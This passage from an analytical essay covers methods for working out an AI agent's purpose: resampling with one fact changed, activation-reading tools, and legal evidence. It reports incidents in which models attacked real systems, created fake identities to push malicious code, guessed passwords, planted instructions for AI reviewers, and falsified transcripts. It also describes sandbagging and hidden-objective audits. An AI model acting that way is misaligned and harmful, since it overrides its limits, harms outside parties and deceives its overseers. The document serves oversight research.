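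Causation is the harder condition for any answer about why an agent delegated. Barez and colleagues describe a simple case in which a model's explanation did not meet this condition. Researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, and found that it combined a rough estimate of the total with other calculations. When they asked it how it had got the answer, it described carrying digits from one column to the next, which is how children learn to add at school but not what the model had done. "I used the subagent because it was better suited to the job" could be the same sort of answer, since people usually explain delegation that way.

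The test applies equally to denials and confessions. An investigator who dismisses "I was authorised" as something the model would say anyway has no better reason to rely on "I should have stopped", which training may also have made more likely. Courts can treat a human confession as stronger evidence than a denial because people seldom admit things that will harm them. Nobody has shown that a model's admissions harm it in any comparable way.

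Investigators need not exclude every such answer, because an answer that proves nothing by itself can still be useful as a lead. If the database agent answers that only the subagent had an export tool, the investigator can check the configuration. If it answers that it did not know about the bar, the investigator can check whether the bar was in the text it was reading at the time. In *Wroe*, Timms's account of his reasons became much less convincing once the tribunal compared it with the accountants' letter. Investigators likewise need to compare an agent's account with records that the agent did not write.

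## Re-running an AI agent's decision with one fact changed

Investigators can also check an agent's account by re-running the model from the point of its decision, with the fact it gave as its reason changed. In *BlackRock*, Richard Kushel claimed that the loans would have gone ahead even if the tax benefit had vanished at the last minute, but nobody could test this. A developer that has kept the model and its transcript can test a similar claim by an AI agent repeatedly.

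### How resampling works

Researchers call this method resampling. A language model chooses each fragment of text partly at random, so it may act differently each time it starts from the same transcript. One re-run therefore proves little, and researchers compare how often the model does something across many. For the agent that had a subagent export database records, the steps would be:

1. Choose a point shortly before the agent commits to the handover.
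2. Rebuild the text the model was reading at that point, including any summary that had replaced earlier material.
3. Change one fact, such as whether the export bar exists, and leave the rest alone.
4. Run the model many times from the original text and many times from the edited text. A simulator, often another AI model, supplies the results of any tools it uses, so that no real system is affected.
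5. Count how often the agent delegates in each set of runs, and compare the two rates.

Kushel's answer shows why it matters where a re-run starts. By the last minute it was too late to change the structure, so the loans could have gone ahead without the tax benefit even if tax was the only reason anyone had planned them. Likewise, an investigator who restarts an agent late in its plan may learn how readily it gives up the plan, but little about why the agent chose it.

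Both rates should come from re-runs, because the original run may have been unusual. In one of Anthropic's four incidents, an internal research model stopped its attack when it recognised a real company. When Anthropic restarted the model from that point, it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of runs.

### Mythos 5 and signs of a real system

Mythos 5 had written throughout the incident that it was in a simulation. To test whether this affected its decisions, Anthropic restarted it just before it committed to publishing the malicious package. The researchers edited the latest tool result to make the system look more real or more fake, for example by adding genuine or fake certificate details, and let the model continue for five turns.

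When Mythos 5 saw signs that its target was a real system, the share of runs in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. But it took actions outside its test environment in about 45% of runs, whichever evidence it saw. If the attack had been acceptable to it because of the belief it stated, that it was in a simulation, weakening that belief should have reduced the attacks. Signs of a fake system should have reduced them if the model had been trying to harm real people, but they didn't. The harm therefore looks more like an effect the model was prepared to risk than its purpose.

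The outcome changed when Anthropic added a line to the tool result identifying the host as live on the public internet and not a replica. Mythos 5 then never published the package by its original route, although in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated place to publish it. The model seems to have ignored signs that the host was probably real when it could explain them away, but to have acted on a direct statement that the host was real. An investigator who had tried only the weaker signs would have concluded that whether the target was real made no difference to what Mythos 5 did.

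Anthropic also inserted a reminder from the user that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of runs when the reminder came immediately before its next action, in 55% when it had taken one turn since the reminder, and in 40% after three turns. Without a reminder it never stopped. Anthropic describes this as momentum, and saw the same pattern in the other two incidents it studied closely. An agent that delegates a forbidden export long after reading the rule may therefore be continuing a plan after the rule has lost its influence, rather than using the subagent to evade the rule.

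### Opus 4.7 and permission

Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but claimed to have permission. Anthropic restarted it with different pieces of information added to the transcript and counted how often it went on to use the company's site.

| Information added | Only read pages or data | Changed data, scanned the site or tried to bypass a login | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 21% | 69% |
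| A registration record showing a years-old business | 50% | 17% | 67% |
| A notice on the site denying access | 21% | 2% | 23% |
| A note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Some differences between such rates are due to chance. Anthropic's percentages fit 48 runs of each version, in which case Opus 4.7 used the site 33 times with no addition, 32 times with the registration record and 11 times with the notice. The gap between 33 and 32 means nothing. For the gap between 69% and 23%, the standard error, which measures the typical size of chance variation, is

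√(0.69 × 0.31/48 + 0.23 × 0.77/48) ≈ 0.09

or 9 percentage points. The gap is 46 points, about five times as large, so chance is a very unlikely explanation.

The registration record added little to what Opus 4.7 had already accepted, but it is a useful control because it shows that adding information to the transcript does not by itself make the model back off. The model did back off when it read the notice. An agent determined to get past a restriction would have been less likely to do so, which is fairly good evidence that Opus 4.7 was not trying to evade a ban on access.

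This result is weaker evidence that the model had believed it had permission. In its reasoning, the model questioned who owned the site or who had authorised the attack in only 1.5% of re-runs. It may therefore not have thought about permission until it read the notice, which would be carelessness rather than evasion.

Researchers can also edit the model's own reasoning. Anthropic's internal research model stopped in every run when Anthropic started its reasoning with a statement that its target was real, and never stopped when the starting statement was that the internet was simulated. A belief stated in the reasoning can therefore control the model's conduct, but these runs do not show that the model would have written that belief unprompted.

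In another version, Anthropic told the same model that it could end the task without penalty if a fault had made the task impossible. The model ended the task every time, within four turns of finding that its target had shut down. It may have persisted in the original run in large part because it had no accepted way to stop.

### The UK AI Security Institute's incident

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was comparing two simulated networks built for hacking exercises. According to its *Incident Report*, it did 122 runs with seven models. In ten of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Unlike Anthropic, the institute had deliberately left internet access on, and it had switched off the filters that normally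 block dangerous hacking.

In the worst run, Mythos 5 tried to put malicious code into an open-source project on GitHub, a site where developers share software. It created several fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer into approving the change. A human reviewer noticed the malicious code and rejected it, and the institute found no evidence of real-world harm.

One agent also left public messages on GitHub offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found and used them. This is closer to delegation than anything in Anthropic's incidents, but the agent left its offer open to whoever found it, rather than choosing a helper because some rule didn't apply to that helper.

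Mistakes in UK AISI's instructions put the intended solution off limits in some runs. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Mythos 5 tried the forbidden route in seven of ten such runs. But the institute found that some agents also went beyond the task when they had the correct instructions, so an impossible task does not fully explain Mythos 5's conduct.

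Anthropic and the institute published separate investigations on 23 October. Anthropic found unauthorised actions in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs. XenoSpectrum reports that in six of the eight less serious runs, the model repeatedly guessed at the evaluation computer's password. In five, it expected an AI to review its code and tried to plant instructions for the reviewer.

### What Mythos 5 answered and what it did

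In the institute's investigation, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) compared the model's conduct with its answers under the same conditions. They started from the summary Mythos 5 would have been reading just before it submitted the malicious code. They replaced misleading words, such as "personas" for the maintainers, and then added up to 16 clarifications. Some stated that the maintainers were not authorised targets or warned that the attack would affect real people.

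The researchers ran the model 25 times at each of nine levels of clarification, from none to all 16. Each run could last up to 50 turns, with simulated tool results. In separate runs, they gave the model the same summaries and asked it about the maintainer and the scope of the exercise.

With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. But it continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 clarifications. When the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still continued in three of 25 runs.

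The edited summary still contained the model's own ranked list of next steps, most of which were part of the attack. A model will naturally look at that list when it resumes its task and at the warnings when it is asked about harm, which may explain much of the gap between the model's answers and its conduct. The researchers counted preparing an attack as continuing it, so not every run included a completed harmful act.

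A similar explanation may account for the difference from Anthropic's result, in which one line was enough to stop the original plan. Anthropic's line was in the latest tool result, before the model had committed to its plan, whereas the institute's clarifications were in a summary of an attack already under way.

One clarification was that nothing in the test network used the GitHub project, so the attack could not produce the hidden information Mythos 5 was looking for. If the model accepted this and wanted only to complete the exercise, it had no reason to continue. But when the researchers questioned it during the attack, it answered more and more often that the maintainer was simulated and that attacking would help with the task.

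It had rarely learned anything that supported these answers. The researchers had another model, Opus 5, judge whether the tool results in each run pointed to a link between the maintainer and the exercise. The results pointed against a link in 18 of 25 runs and supported a link in only one.

Mythos 5's arguments were also poor. In 90% of its answers about whether the maintainer was real, it cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human developers use such assistants. In 34% it argued that the exercise must have a reliable solution, which assumes that attacking the maintainer was the intended one. Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning and think the motive was probably to complete the task.

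Other models also showed the gap between answers and conduct seen in Mythos 5. Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked under conditions where, when asked, they said that attacking would harm real people. But when they were asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three of them. A model's answer to one question is therefore an unreliable guide to what it will do, and its answer to a slightly different question may give a different impression.

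These answers are evidence of something like knowledge, which the tribunal in *Burlington* distinguished from purpose. Mythos 5 could recognise the harm when asked and went ahead anyway, which is good evidence of recklessness but not of an aim to cause harm.

### Why newer models behaved better

Anthropic and the institute also tested newer models in fully simulated hacking exercises, and both found large improvements. Anthropic's figures come from its September assessment.

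| Model | Anthropic: took at least one severely harmful action | AISI: tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 60% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 8% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0.3% |

Anthropic's rates are higher partly because it counted more kinds of conduct, including faking an identity, and because it used a simulator to try to provoke misconduct. The institute used 100 different scenarios and counted only the last stage of an attack.

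XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic thinks better alignment training may have contributed to the improvement, while the institute cannot rule out that the newer models were cautious because they recognised that they were being tested.

Anthropic has some experimental support for its view. In September it compared the released Mythos 5 with a version trained from the same midpoint on more exercises that reward a model for stopping at a legitimate obstacle. On a scale of 1 to 10, where 10 is the most biased reasoning, the released version averaged about 4.1 and the other about 2.8. The lower score is not conclusive, because the same exercises might also teach a model to recognise tests of this kind.

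Järviniemi and colleagues found that the possibility of an alignment test came up in Mythos 5's reasoning in only 2% of runs, but much more often in the reasoning of newer Claude models. They were therefore not confident that training caused the improvement.

Transcripts of real incidents avoid some of the problem because they contain fewer signs of a simulation. At the point where Mythos 5 had committed to its plan, Opus 5 declined the next step every time and Mythos 5.1 declined about 85% of the time, compared with 23% for Mythos 5. But on the internal research model's transcript, Opus 5 almost always went ahead. Each test covered only one turn, and the newer models were continuing from another model's actions. Training probably explains some of the improvement, but nobody knows how much.

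### A test for delegation

None of these experiments gave the agent a subagent with different permissions, but researchers could adapt the method to the database example. They would vary three facts:

- whether the agent may export the records itself
- whether delegating the export saves effort
- whether the export rule also binds the subagent

Each has two settings, so the full test has eight versions. The table shows invented results for two agents in the four versions where the rule does not bind the subagent.

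| Direct export | Delegating saves effort | Agent A delegates | Agent B delegates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allowed | No | 5% | 5% |
| Allowed | Yes | 10% | 70% |
| Barred | No | 60% | 10% |
| Barred | Yes | 65% | 75% |

If the original handover took place under the conditions in the last row, the two agents would look much alike, but they differ in the other rows. The bar makes Agent A 55 percentage points more likely to delegate, whether or not delegating saves effort. It makes Agent B only 5 points more likely to delegate, while saving effort adds 65 points. These results would indicate that Agent A delegates to get past the bar and Agent B delegates to divide up the work.

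Changing the third fact helps to show how Agent A interprets the rule. In these versions, the rule expressly covers exports through a subagent, but the software still lets the subagent make them. If Agent A kept delegating, it would be breaking a rule that plainly applied to it, which would be the strongest evidence of evasion. If it stopped, it might have misread the original rule, or it might have knowingly used a gap in it until the gap closed, as a taxpayer who lawfully avoids tax may stop when the legislature closes a loophole. Agent A's written reasoning, and whether it openly reported the handover, could help to distinguish these explanations.

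Two more versions would be useful. In the first, no rule forbids direct export, but the export tool is broken. An agent that delegates as often in this version as it does when a rule forbids export may be treating the rule as just another fault to work around. In the second, the agent can report that it could not export the records and end the task without penalty. An agent that usually did so would seem less determined to get the file by any means.

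Anthropic's reminder test suggests that researchers should put each change where the agent first learned the original fact. A new warning just before the handover might stop almost any agent, whatever its reason for delegating. Researchers should also start the re-run before the agent first considers using the subagent, and give the agent a copy of the database filled with invented records. A convincing copy would be easier to build than a convincing simulated internet, because the agent would need only the company's own tools.

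In a few re-runs, Anthropic applied a safety filter that denied certain actions. Mythos 5 often tried a similar action by another route, while Opus 4.7 generally stopped attacking the real company. The models might differ similarly in a delegation test, but a model trying another route itself is not the same as it giving the job to another agent.

### Recognised tests, inherited conduct and single runs

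A model that suspects it is being tested may behave differently. It may take more harmful actions if it thinks its surroundings are fake, because it expects no victims, or fewer if it thinks somebody is testing its alignment. In the institute's 100 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, so its behaviour is hard to interpret. An agent that recognised the delegation test might stop using the subagent in every version, leaving researchers with no difference to measure.

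Re-runs also keep everything the agent did before the starting point. In the institute's experiment, the agent had already posted a malicious request on the project's page. Models that declined to continue typically left their earlier actions against the maintainer in place. Starting earlier reduces this problem, but then fewer runs may reach the decision the investigator wants to study.

Even a large difference in rates shows a tendency but does not prove why the agent acted as it did in a particular run. In the last row of the invented table, Agent A delegates in 65 of every 100 runs, compared with 10 when direct export is allowed. If the bar never prevents a handover that would otherwise have happened, it accounts for 55 of those 65, or about 85%. For Agent B the figure is 5 of 75, or about 7%. A handover picked at random from Agent A's runs was probably due to the bar, but the one under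 investigation could be among the 10 in every 65 that would have happened anyway.

The bar can also cause a handover when the agent's purpose isn't evasion. Suppose the software displays an error message with a recommendation to use the subagent whenever the agent tries a direct export. The agent might then delegate in nearly every run with the bar and almost never without it, only because it was following the message.

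## Reading a model's internal activity

Re-running an agent can show that a restriction made it more likely to delegate, but not whether it was evading the restriction or just following an error message. Investigators who have the model's weights can look for the answer in its activations, the numbers it computed as it processed the text. Activations are part of the computation that produced the action, whereas a transcript holds only what the agent read and wrote. But people can't interpret these numbers directly, and the tools that translate them make mistakes.

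### How the tools work

A language model processes text in a series of stages called layers. For each fragment of text, each layer produces an activation, which is a list of thousands of numbers. Many concepts correspond to particular patterns in the lists, and researchers have several tools for detecting these patterns.

The simplest is a probe, like those that researchers used on the Othello network. They might train one to tell activations from honest statements apart from activations from dishonest ones. A linear probe multiplies each number in an activation by a weight and adds up the results:

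score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ

h₁ to hₙ are the numbers in the activation, and w₁ to wₙ are the weights the probe has learned. A high score means the activation resembles those from the dishonest examples, but the resemblance may be unrelated to dishonesty. If the dishonest examples happened to contain more negative sentences, the probe may have learned to detect those instead.

A sparse autoencoder learns a large set of patterns, called features, without labelled examples, and approximates each activation as a sum of a few of them. Researchers work out what a feature stands for by reading the passages in which it is strongest. The set may have no feature for what an investigator wants to find.

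To use the template lens, researchers take a single word and average the activations that come just before it in a large collection of text. They then measure how closely an activation from the agent's transcript resembles that average. A close match for "probably" suggests that the model was representing something like doubt, even if it wrote a different word next.

A natural language autoencoder gives its results in sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, build one from two further copies of the model they are studying. One copy, the verbaliser, receives a single activation and writes a description of it. The other, the reconstructor, receives only the description and tries to reproduce the activation. The researchers train the pair to make the average error as small as possible:

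error = ‖h − ĥ‖²

Here h is the original activation, ĥ is the reconstruction, and the double bars denote the distance between them. The researchers convert the error into a score, which is 0 if the reconstructor does no better than always outputting the average activation and 1 if the reconstruction is exact. Their autoencoders scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

If the reconstructor can recover most of an activation from a description, the description must contain much of the activation's information. But the training does not reward descriptions for being true, and they often contain invented details. For example, one description of an activation from a couplet about a hungry rabbit quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which did not appear in the text.

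Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compared many such claims with the original text. Claims were right more often when they concerned broad themes rather than specific details, and when they recurred at several neighbouring fragments rather than appearing once. Nobody can check a claim about the model's reasoning this way, so the researchers look for recurring themes in the descriptions and try to confirm what they find by another method.

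### What the tools showed in the incidents

In September 2026 Anthropic used the template lens and natural language autoencoders to examine whether Mythos 5 had privately doubted its stated belief that it was in a simulation. Anthropic applied the template lens to sentences in which the model called its environment simulated. Although the model had not written words of doubt there, such as "probably" and "perhaps", these words had raised scores at 11.6% of positions in the sentences, compared with 8.2% in a matched control.

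A likelihood ratio gives a rough idea of how little this proves. Suppose an investigator starts by thinking there is a 20% chance that Mythos 5 had unspoken doubts, which is odds of 1 to 4. If 11.6% is how often the signal appears when a model has doubts and 8.2% is how often it appears when it has none, the ratio is about 1.4:

1/4 × 1.4 = 0.35

Odds of 0.35 to 1 are a probability of about 26%. Even that figure assumes that the control shows how a model without doubts would look, and nobody knows whether it does. The investigator also can't multiply by 1.4 again for every position with a raised score, because the positions all come from one transcript and those without a raised score count slightly the other way.

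Mythos 5 explicitly called its environment simulated in 234 of its actions. In 44 of these, or 19%, the autoencoder's description of the model's internal activity referred to something as real. Anthropic counted only cases where the surrounding text did not contain the word "real" or question the simulation, because the autoencoder might otherwise have taken the idea from that text. At one point the model wrote that it was at a simulated checkout page of the payment company Stripe, while the description referred to a real Stripe page that had just loaded.

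There are innocent explanations for this too. "Real" might have meant a working page rather than an error message. Or the activation might have carried information about the page, which was in fact genuine, without the model having concluded anything from it. To judge the 19%, an investigator would need to know how often the descriptions refer to things as real when the same model is working in a convincing simulation.

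Anthropic also applied the autoencoder to 2,430 answers in which Mythos 5 said that its actions were harmless and its environment simulated, and found stable signs of rationalisation in 103 of them (4%). Signs counted as stable if at least three of five separate sets of descriptions showed them at ten or more fragments of the answer. One description referred to "building a justification for continuing".

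Anthropic itself offers an innocent explanation for this result. In these answers the model was arguing that its environment was simulated, and it would probably have carried on with the task afterwards. The description may therefore accurately summarise what the model was writing, with no hidden motive behind it.

As a control, Anthropic asked the internal research model whether it would continue if it knew for certain that its target was real. In 225 of 300 answers the model said it would not, but in 210 of those 225 it continued anyway, usually after arguing that the target was simulated. Ten of the 210 contained stable signs of rationalisation. Anthropic found no reliable sign of it in answers where the model accepted that the targets were real and stopped.

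The control does not rule out the innocent reading, because an answer in which the model stops contains no argument for continuing that the tool could summarise. A better comparison would use answers in which a model argues, correctly and with good reason, that it is in a simulation. If the descriptions still mentioned rationalisation, the tool would be describing the form of the argument rather than the motive for it.

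Anthropic says its findings about Mythos 5 are inconclusive on their own and only weakly suggest that the model's statements did not fully reflect its internal state. It gives them some weight because the model's contradictory answers to questions suggest the same thing. That agreement is weaker evidence in the case of the 103 answers, because the tool was reading activations from answers that Anthropic already had reason to distrust.

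### Representing, believing and acting

An investigator could use readings like these to support any of three claims:

1. The model represented a concept, such as the real internet.
2. The model believed something about it, such as that its target was on the real internet.
3. The model acted as it did because of that belief.

These tools give the most direct evidence about what a model represents. When the template lens and the autoencoder indicate similar concepts, Anthropic treats the match as meaningful evidence that the activations encoded those concepts. Such a match would prove very little about the database agent's intent, because any agent that has just read a rule against exporting records will represent the rule and the records, whatever it intends to do next. A description such as "the subagent can export" might only repeat the instructions for a tool.

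Belief is harder to establish because nobody can observe it directly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues faced this problem when they studied whether Claude Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested. They had no correct answer to compare their readings with, so they changed things that should affect the suspicion and checked whether the readings changed too. For example, they rewrote the prompts of eleven tests to look more like ordinary requests. Signs of suspicion became less common or stayed the same in all eleven, although some of the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

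The readings also differed between tests and ordinary use. Anthropic's research summary, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), reports signs of suspicion on 26% of the problems in a popular coding test and in fewer than 1% of ordinary conversations. But the method made errors in both directions. It flagged two of 50 coding sessions by Anthropic staff, but both were conversations about designing tests, and the topic probably caused the false flags. In another test, it detected suspicion less often than the model openly expressed it, apparently because the researchers sampled only 50 fragments of each long response.

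Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore use the readings to compare situations, not to estimate how strongly a model believes something. Researchers could do the same with Mythos 5 by showing it genuine and fake security certificates and counting how often the descriptions call its surroundings real. For the database agent, they could reword the export rule to include or exclude subagents. If the reading stayed the same under both wordings, it would be poor evidence of what the agent believed about the rule.

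The timing of a reading also matters. In another experiment, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Opus 4.6 to use a code tool for a sum whose answer was 491, but rigged the tool to return 492. The model answered 491 without mentioning the tool's different result. The descriptions referred to deception where the model wrote its answer, but not before. The researchers concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy as it answered and had not planned to deceive. Likewise, if signs of evasion appeared only when an agent reported a finished export, they would be little evidence of why it had delegated.

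A case from the training of Claude Mythos Preview comes closer to a reading of purpose. The model was told to complete a task without macros, which are small stored programs. It used one anyway and added a line to its script stating that it had not. The autoencoder described this line as a trick to mislead the grader, although the model had not written that it meant to mislead anyone.

A person reading the script could easily have drawn the same conclusion, so it is hard to tell how much the tool added. The verbaliser is itself a language model and may guess at a motive, as a model does when asked about another model's transcript. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues speculate that the risk is smaller here because the verbaliser receives only one activation and has less material for working out a story.

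### Changing the activations

To show that a model acted because of something it represented, researchers have to change the representation and see whether the action changes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this in a small experiment. They asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number but gave it instructions containing a formula that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. Without the formula, it always gave an odd number.

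Comparing the two versions already showed that the formula affected the answer. The descriptions suggested how, since they referred to even numbers earning a reward. The researchers then edited the descriptions, changing the reward to a penalty, and passed the original and edited versions through the reconstructor. The difference between the two results gave them a change to make to the model's activations:

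Δ = reconstruction from the edited description − reconstruction from the original

The researchers added a scaled version of Δ to the activation at one fragment of the formula, without changing the text. Opus 4.6 then gave odd numbers much more often than before, and more often than it did after a random change. It still always answered with a number, so the change had not simply confused it. This is good evidence that the model chose even numbers partly because it represented them as rewarded.

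An earlier experiment by the same researchers was less convincing. Before Opus 4.6 wrote the second line of a couplet, the descriptions suggested that it was planning to end the line with "rabbit". Editing the plan to "mouse" changed the ending about half the time. But the edited descriptions contained the word "mouse", so the edit might just have made that word more likely. The edit in the reward experiment did not mention odd numbers.

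Nobody has reported this kind of experiment on an agent's decision to delegate. In the database example, researchers would re-run the decision as before, but change one representation at a time instead of one fact in the text.

| Change to the activations | What a fall in delegation would suggest |
|---|---|
| "The bar does not apply to the subagent" becomes "the bar applies to it too" | The subagent's freedom from the bar was part of the reason |
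| "The subagent will save effort" becomes "the subagent will add effort" | Division of labour was part of the reason |
| "The error message recommends the subagent" becomes "the message recommends stopping" | The agent was following the message |
| A random change of the same size | The method disrupts the agent, so the other results are unreliable |

Researchers could also copy activations from a run without the bar into a run with it, a method called activation patching. If copying one small set of activations made the agent behave as though there were no bar, that set probably carried the bar's influence on the decision.

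Unlike editing the transcript, these methods add no words that might draw the agent's attention to the rule. But the rule is still in the text, and the agent may recover it from there or from activations that the researchers did not change. So even if the agent delegates as often as before, the representation may still have mattered.

Choosing where to intervene is also difficult. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of May and June*, a research digest, Anthropic has used a newer tool, the Jacobian lens, to find a small set of concepts that causally carry a model's reasoning over several steps. Researchers could start with such concepts, but they would still have to find the ones that mattered for the handover in a transcript that might run to hundreds of actions.

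Even a clear causal result would not settle whether the agent meant to evade the rule. If the agent delegated because it represented the subagent as able to export the records, it might have been exploiting a gap in the rule, or it might only have known which agent had the right tool. To tell these apart, researchers would need to change what the agent represented about the rule without changing what it represented about the tool. That may be impossible if the model encodes both as a single fact, such as "the subagent can do this".

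### Tests with a planted aim

In a real incident, nobody knows for certain what the model was aiming at. Researchers can test their tools more strictly by training a model to have a hidden aim and asking other people or AI agents to find it.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to pursue high scores from reward models, the programs that rate a model's answers during training. They first trained it on invented documents about 52 biases that all reward models supposedly shared, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit 47 of these biases and to hide that it was doing so.

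Four teams investigated the model without knowing what aim Marks and colleagues had planted in it. The three teams that had its weights and training data discovered the aim. The fourth could only exchange messages with the model and failed. The successful teams used sparse autoencoders among other methods, but they could also search the training data, which contained the invented documents, so their success does not show that the aim could have been found from activations alone.

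Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later tested that on a model trained in the same way, with an AI agent as the investigator. Anthropic reports that the agent found the aim in 12% to 15% of attempts with a natural language autoencoder and no training data, and in less than 3% with only other tools. The autoencoder helped, but the agent still failed at least 85% of the time. The layer also mattered, because an autoencoder trained on a later layer mentioned some of the biases but never reward models. The verbaliser began as a copy of the altered model, so it might itself have contained information about the invented documents.

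In a larger set of tests, investigators that never looked inside the model did better than those that did. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country. They planted each behaviour in some models with example conversations and in others with documents describing it, and used two methods to train the models not to confess. An agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 then investigated each model, and succeeded if any of its ten guesses about the hidden behaviour was right.

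The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs using only ordinary chat. The best extra tool raised this to 58.0% without access to the target's internal activity. In this tool, a second AI model wrote many varied openings, and the target continued them as plain text, without the usual conversation format. The agent could then read what the target revealed when it was not acting as an assistant.

Tools that read or altered activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models whose behaviour came from documents and who had the weaker training against confession. They made almost no difference on models whose behaviour came from example conversations. Sparse autoencoders helped little with any type of model, and altering activations to make the target more honest cut the overall success rate to 22.3%.

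Sheshadri and colleagues found that the agent sometimes had useful evidence from a tool but ignored it, lost it among irrelevant results or failed to see what it implied. A more capable investigator might therefore get more from the same tools. The planted behaviours were also lasting and could appear in many conversations, which suits an investigator who can send hundreds of prompts. A purpose that an agent formed during one task, however, might leave no trace outside it.

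Every model in both of these studies had something to hide. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) also included models that did not sandbag, or deliberately do worse on a test than they could. One team trained five models, two of which underperformed unless the prompt contained a password. To confuse the investigators, the team was also allowed to give the models harmless but odd habits, such as overusing double negatives.

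A second team spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and applying probes for deception. It classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one of the sandbagging models and wrongly accusing all three innocent ones. The probes detected deception in a sandbagging model, but the odd habits also triggered them. The team found the conflicting results hard to interpret and relied too much on the transcripts.

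With another 80 person-hours and the freedom to train the models further, the team classified two of the five correctly. The most useful method was training on a single correct answer, which brought both sandbagging models up to full performance. It also improved some models that were not sandbagging, so better performance did not prove sandbagging. The game involved only five models and one team, so it cannot give a reliable error rate. It does show that investigators can mistake harmless peculiarities for signs of guilt, as courts sometimes have with badges of fraud.

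### Whether natural aims are easier to find

A planted aim may be easier to find than one that arises naturally. Researchers usually plant it with narrow training material, and Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that simple tools can sometimes recover that material from a model's activations. The investigators also know there is probably something to find. In Taylor and colleagues' game, the password may have made full performance easier to restore than it would be in a model with its own reasons for underperforming.

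Hidden behavior may be easier or harder to detect in practice than in these experiments. Taylor and colleagues trained their models directly to underperform, so the models did not have to reason about it and may have had no concept of what they were doing. A model that worked out a strategy for itself would probably represent that strategy in some form, and might write it down, but it might also notice the investigation and adapt. Sheshadri and colleagues made their models harder to expose by training them not to confess, which ordinary training would not necessarily do.

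The database agent's purpose could be easier or harder to detect for the same reasons. If it reasoned about the gap in the rule just before the handover, investigators would know where to look. If training had made it delegate out of habit whenever a tool was blocked, it might never represent the gap, and investigators might find no sign of evasion even though the agent regularly got round restrictions.

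### How far developers trust the tools

Anthropic's interpretability team has turned away from its original goal of explaining neural networks completely. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on 3 December, Lindsey (2026) describes a shift towards safety work that can produce benefits within about 18 months, including investigations of incidents. Tools that translate activations into text are now the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs in production, but Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

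A year earlier, Google DeepMind's interpretability team described a similar move towards practical problems in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that many techniques for monitoring AI systems are new and that researchers know little about how well they work.

Even so, developers will probably rely on these tools more, because written reasoning is becoming less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If an agent can plan a handover without writing about it, investigators will have only its conduct and its activations to examine.

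The tools are changing quickly. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a new version of the Jacobian lens that more reliably finds the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning. They ask readers to treat the result as preliminary. An investigator who relies on a reading should therefore record which version of the tool produced it and keep the activations, so that others can repeat the analysis with a better tool.

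A negative result is particularly weak evidence. James Henry's *Whatever the Odds* (2026) quotes Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who is optimistic that interpretability can demonstrate misalignment but thinks that failing to find it "tells us little". A company could not clear its agent by showing that an autoencoder found no mention of evasion. The tool might have read the wrong layer or fragment, or its description might have left out the purpose.

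Investigators also need the model and an accurate transcript. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) reports that METR could not query the main model in the attack on Hugging Face, and that OpenAI told METR its own researchers could not either. The agents had looked for ways to falsify their transcripts, and METR found small falsified passages in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. Activations recomputed from a falsified transcript would show how the model responds to the falsified text, not what it was computing during the attack.

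## Bringing evidence about an AI's purpose before a court

To assess an AI agent's purpose, a court would first need access to the model and its records. After the attack on Hugging Face, investigators could not query the main model, so even a perfect method for finding the agent's purpose would have been little use. A court would also need good reason to trust the method, and a legal rule under which the agent's purpose affected somebody's liability.

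### Who holds the evidence

In the database example, the company that ran the agent has the permission settings and a log of the tools the agent used. The developer has the weights and often the only complete copy of the agent's reasoning. If customers sue the company over the exported records, the developer isn't a party to the case, and both sides may need a court order to get evidence from the developer. If customers sue the developer instead, the defendant holds most of the evidence.

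The court also needs the version of the model that acted. One of Anthropic's four incidents involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, so tests on the released model could give different results. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes a similar point about safety testing. Until recently, outside evaluators often saw only the final version, shortly before release. Testing that version could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which happened much earlier in development.

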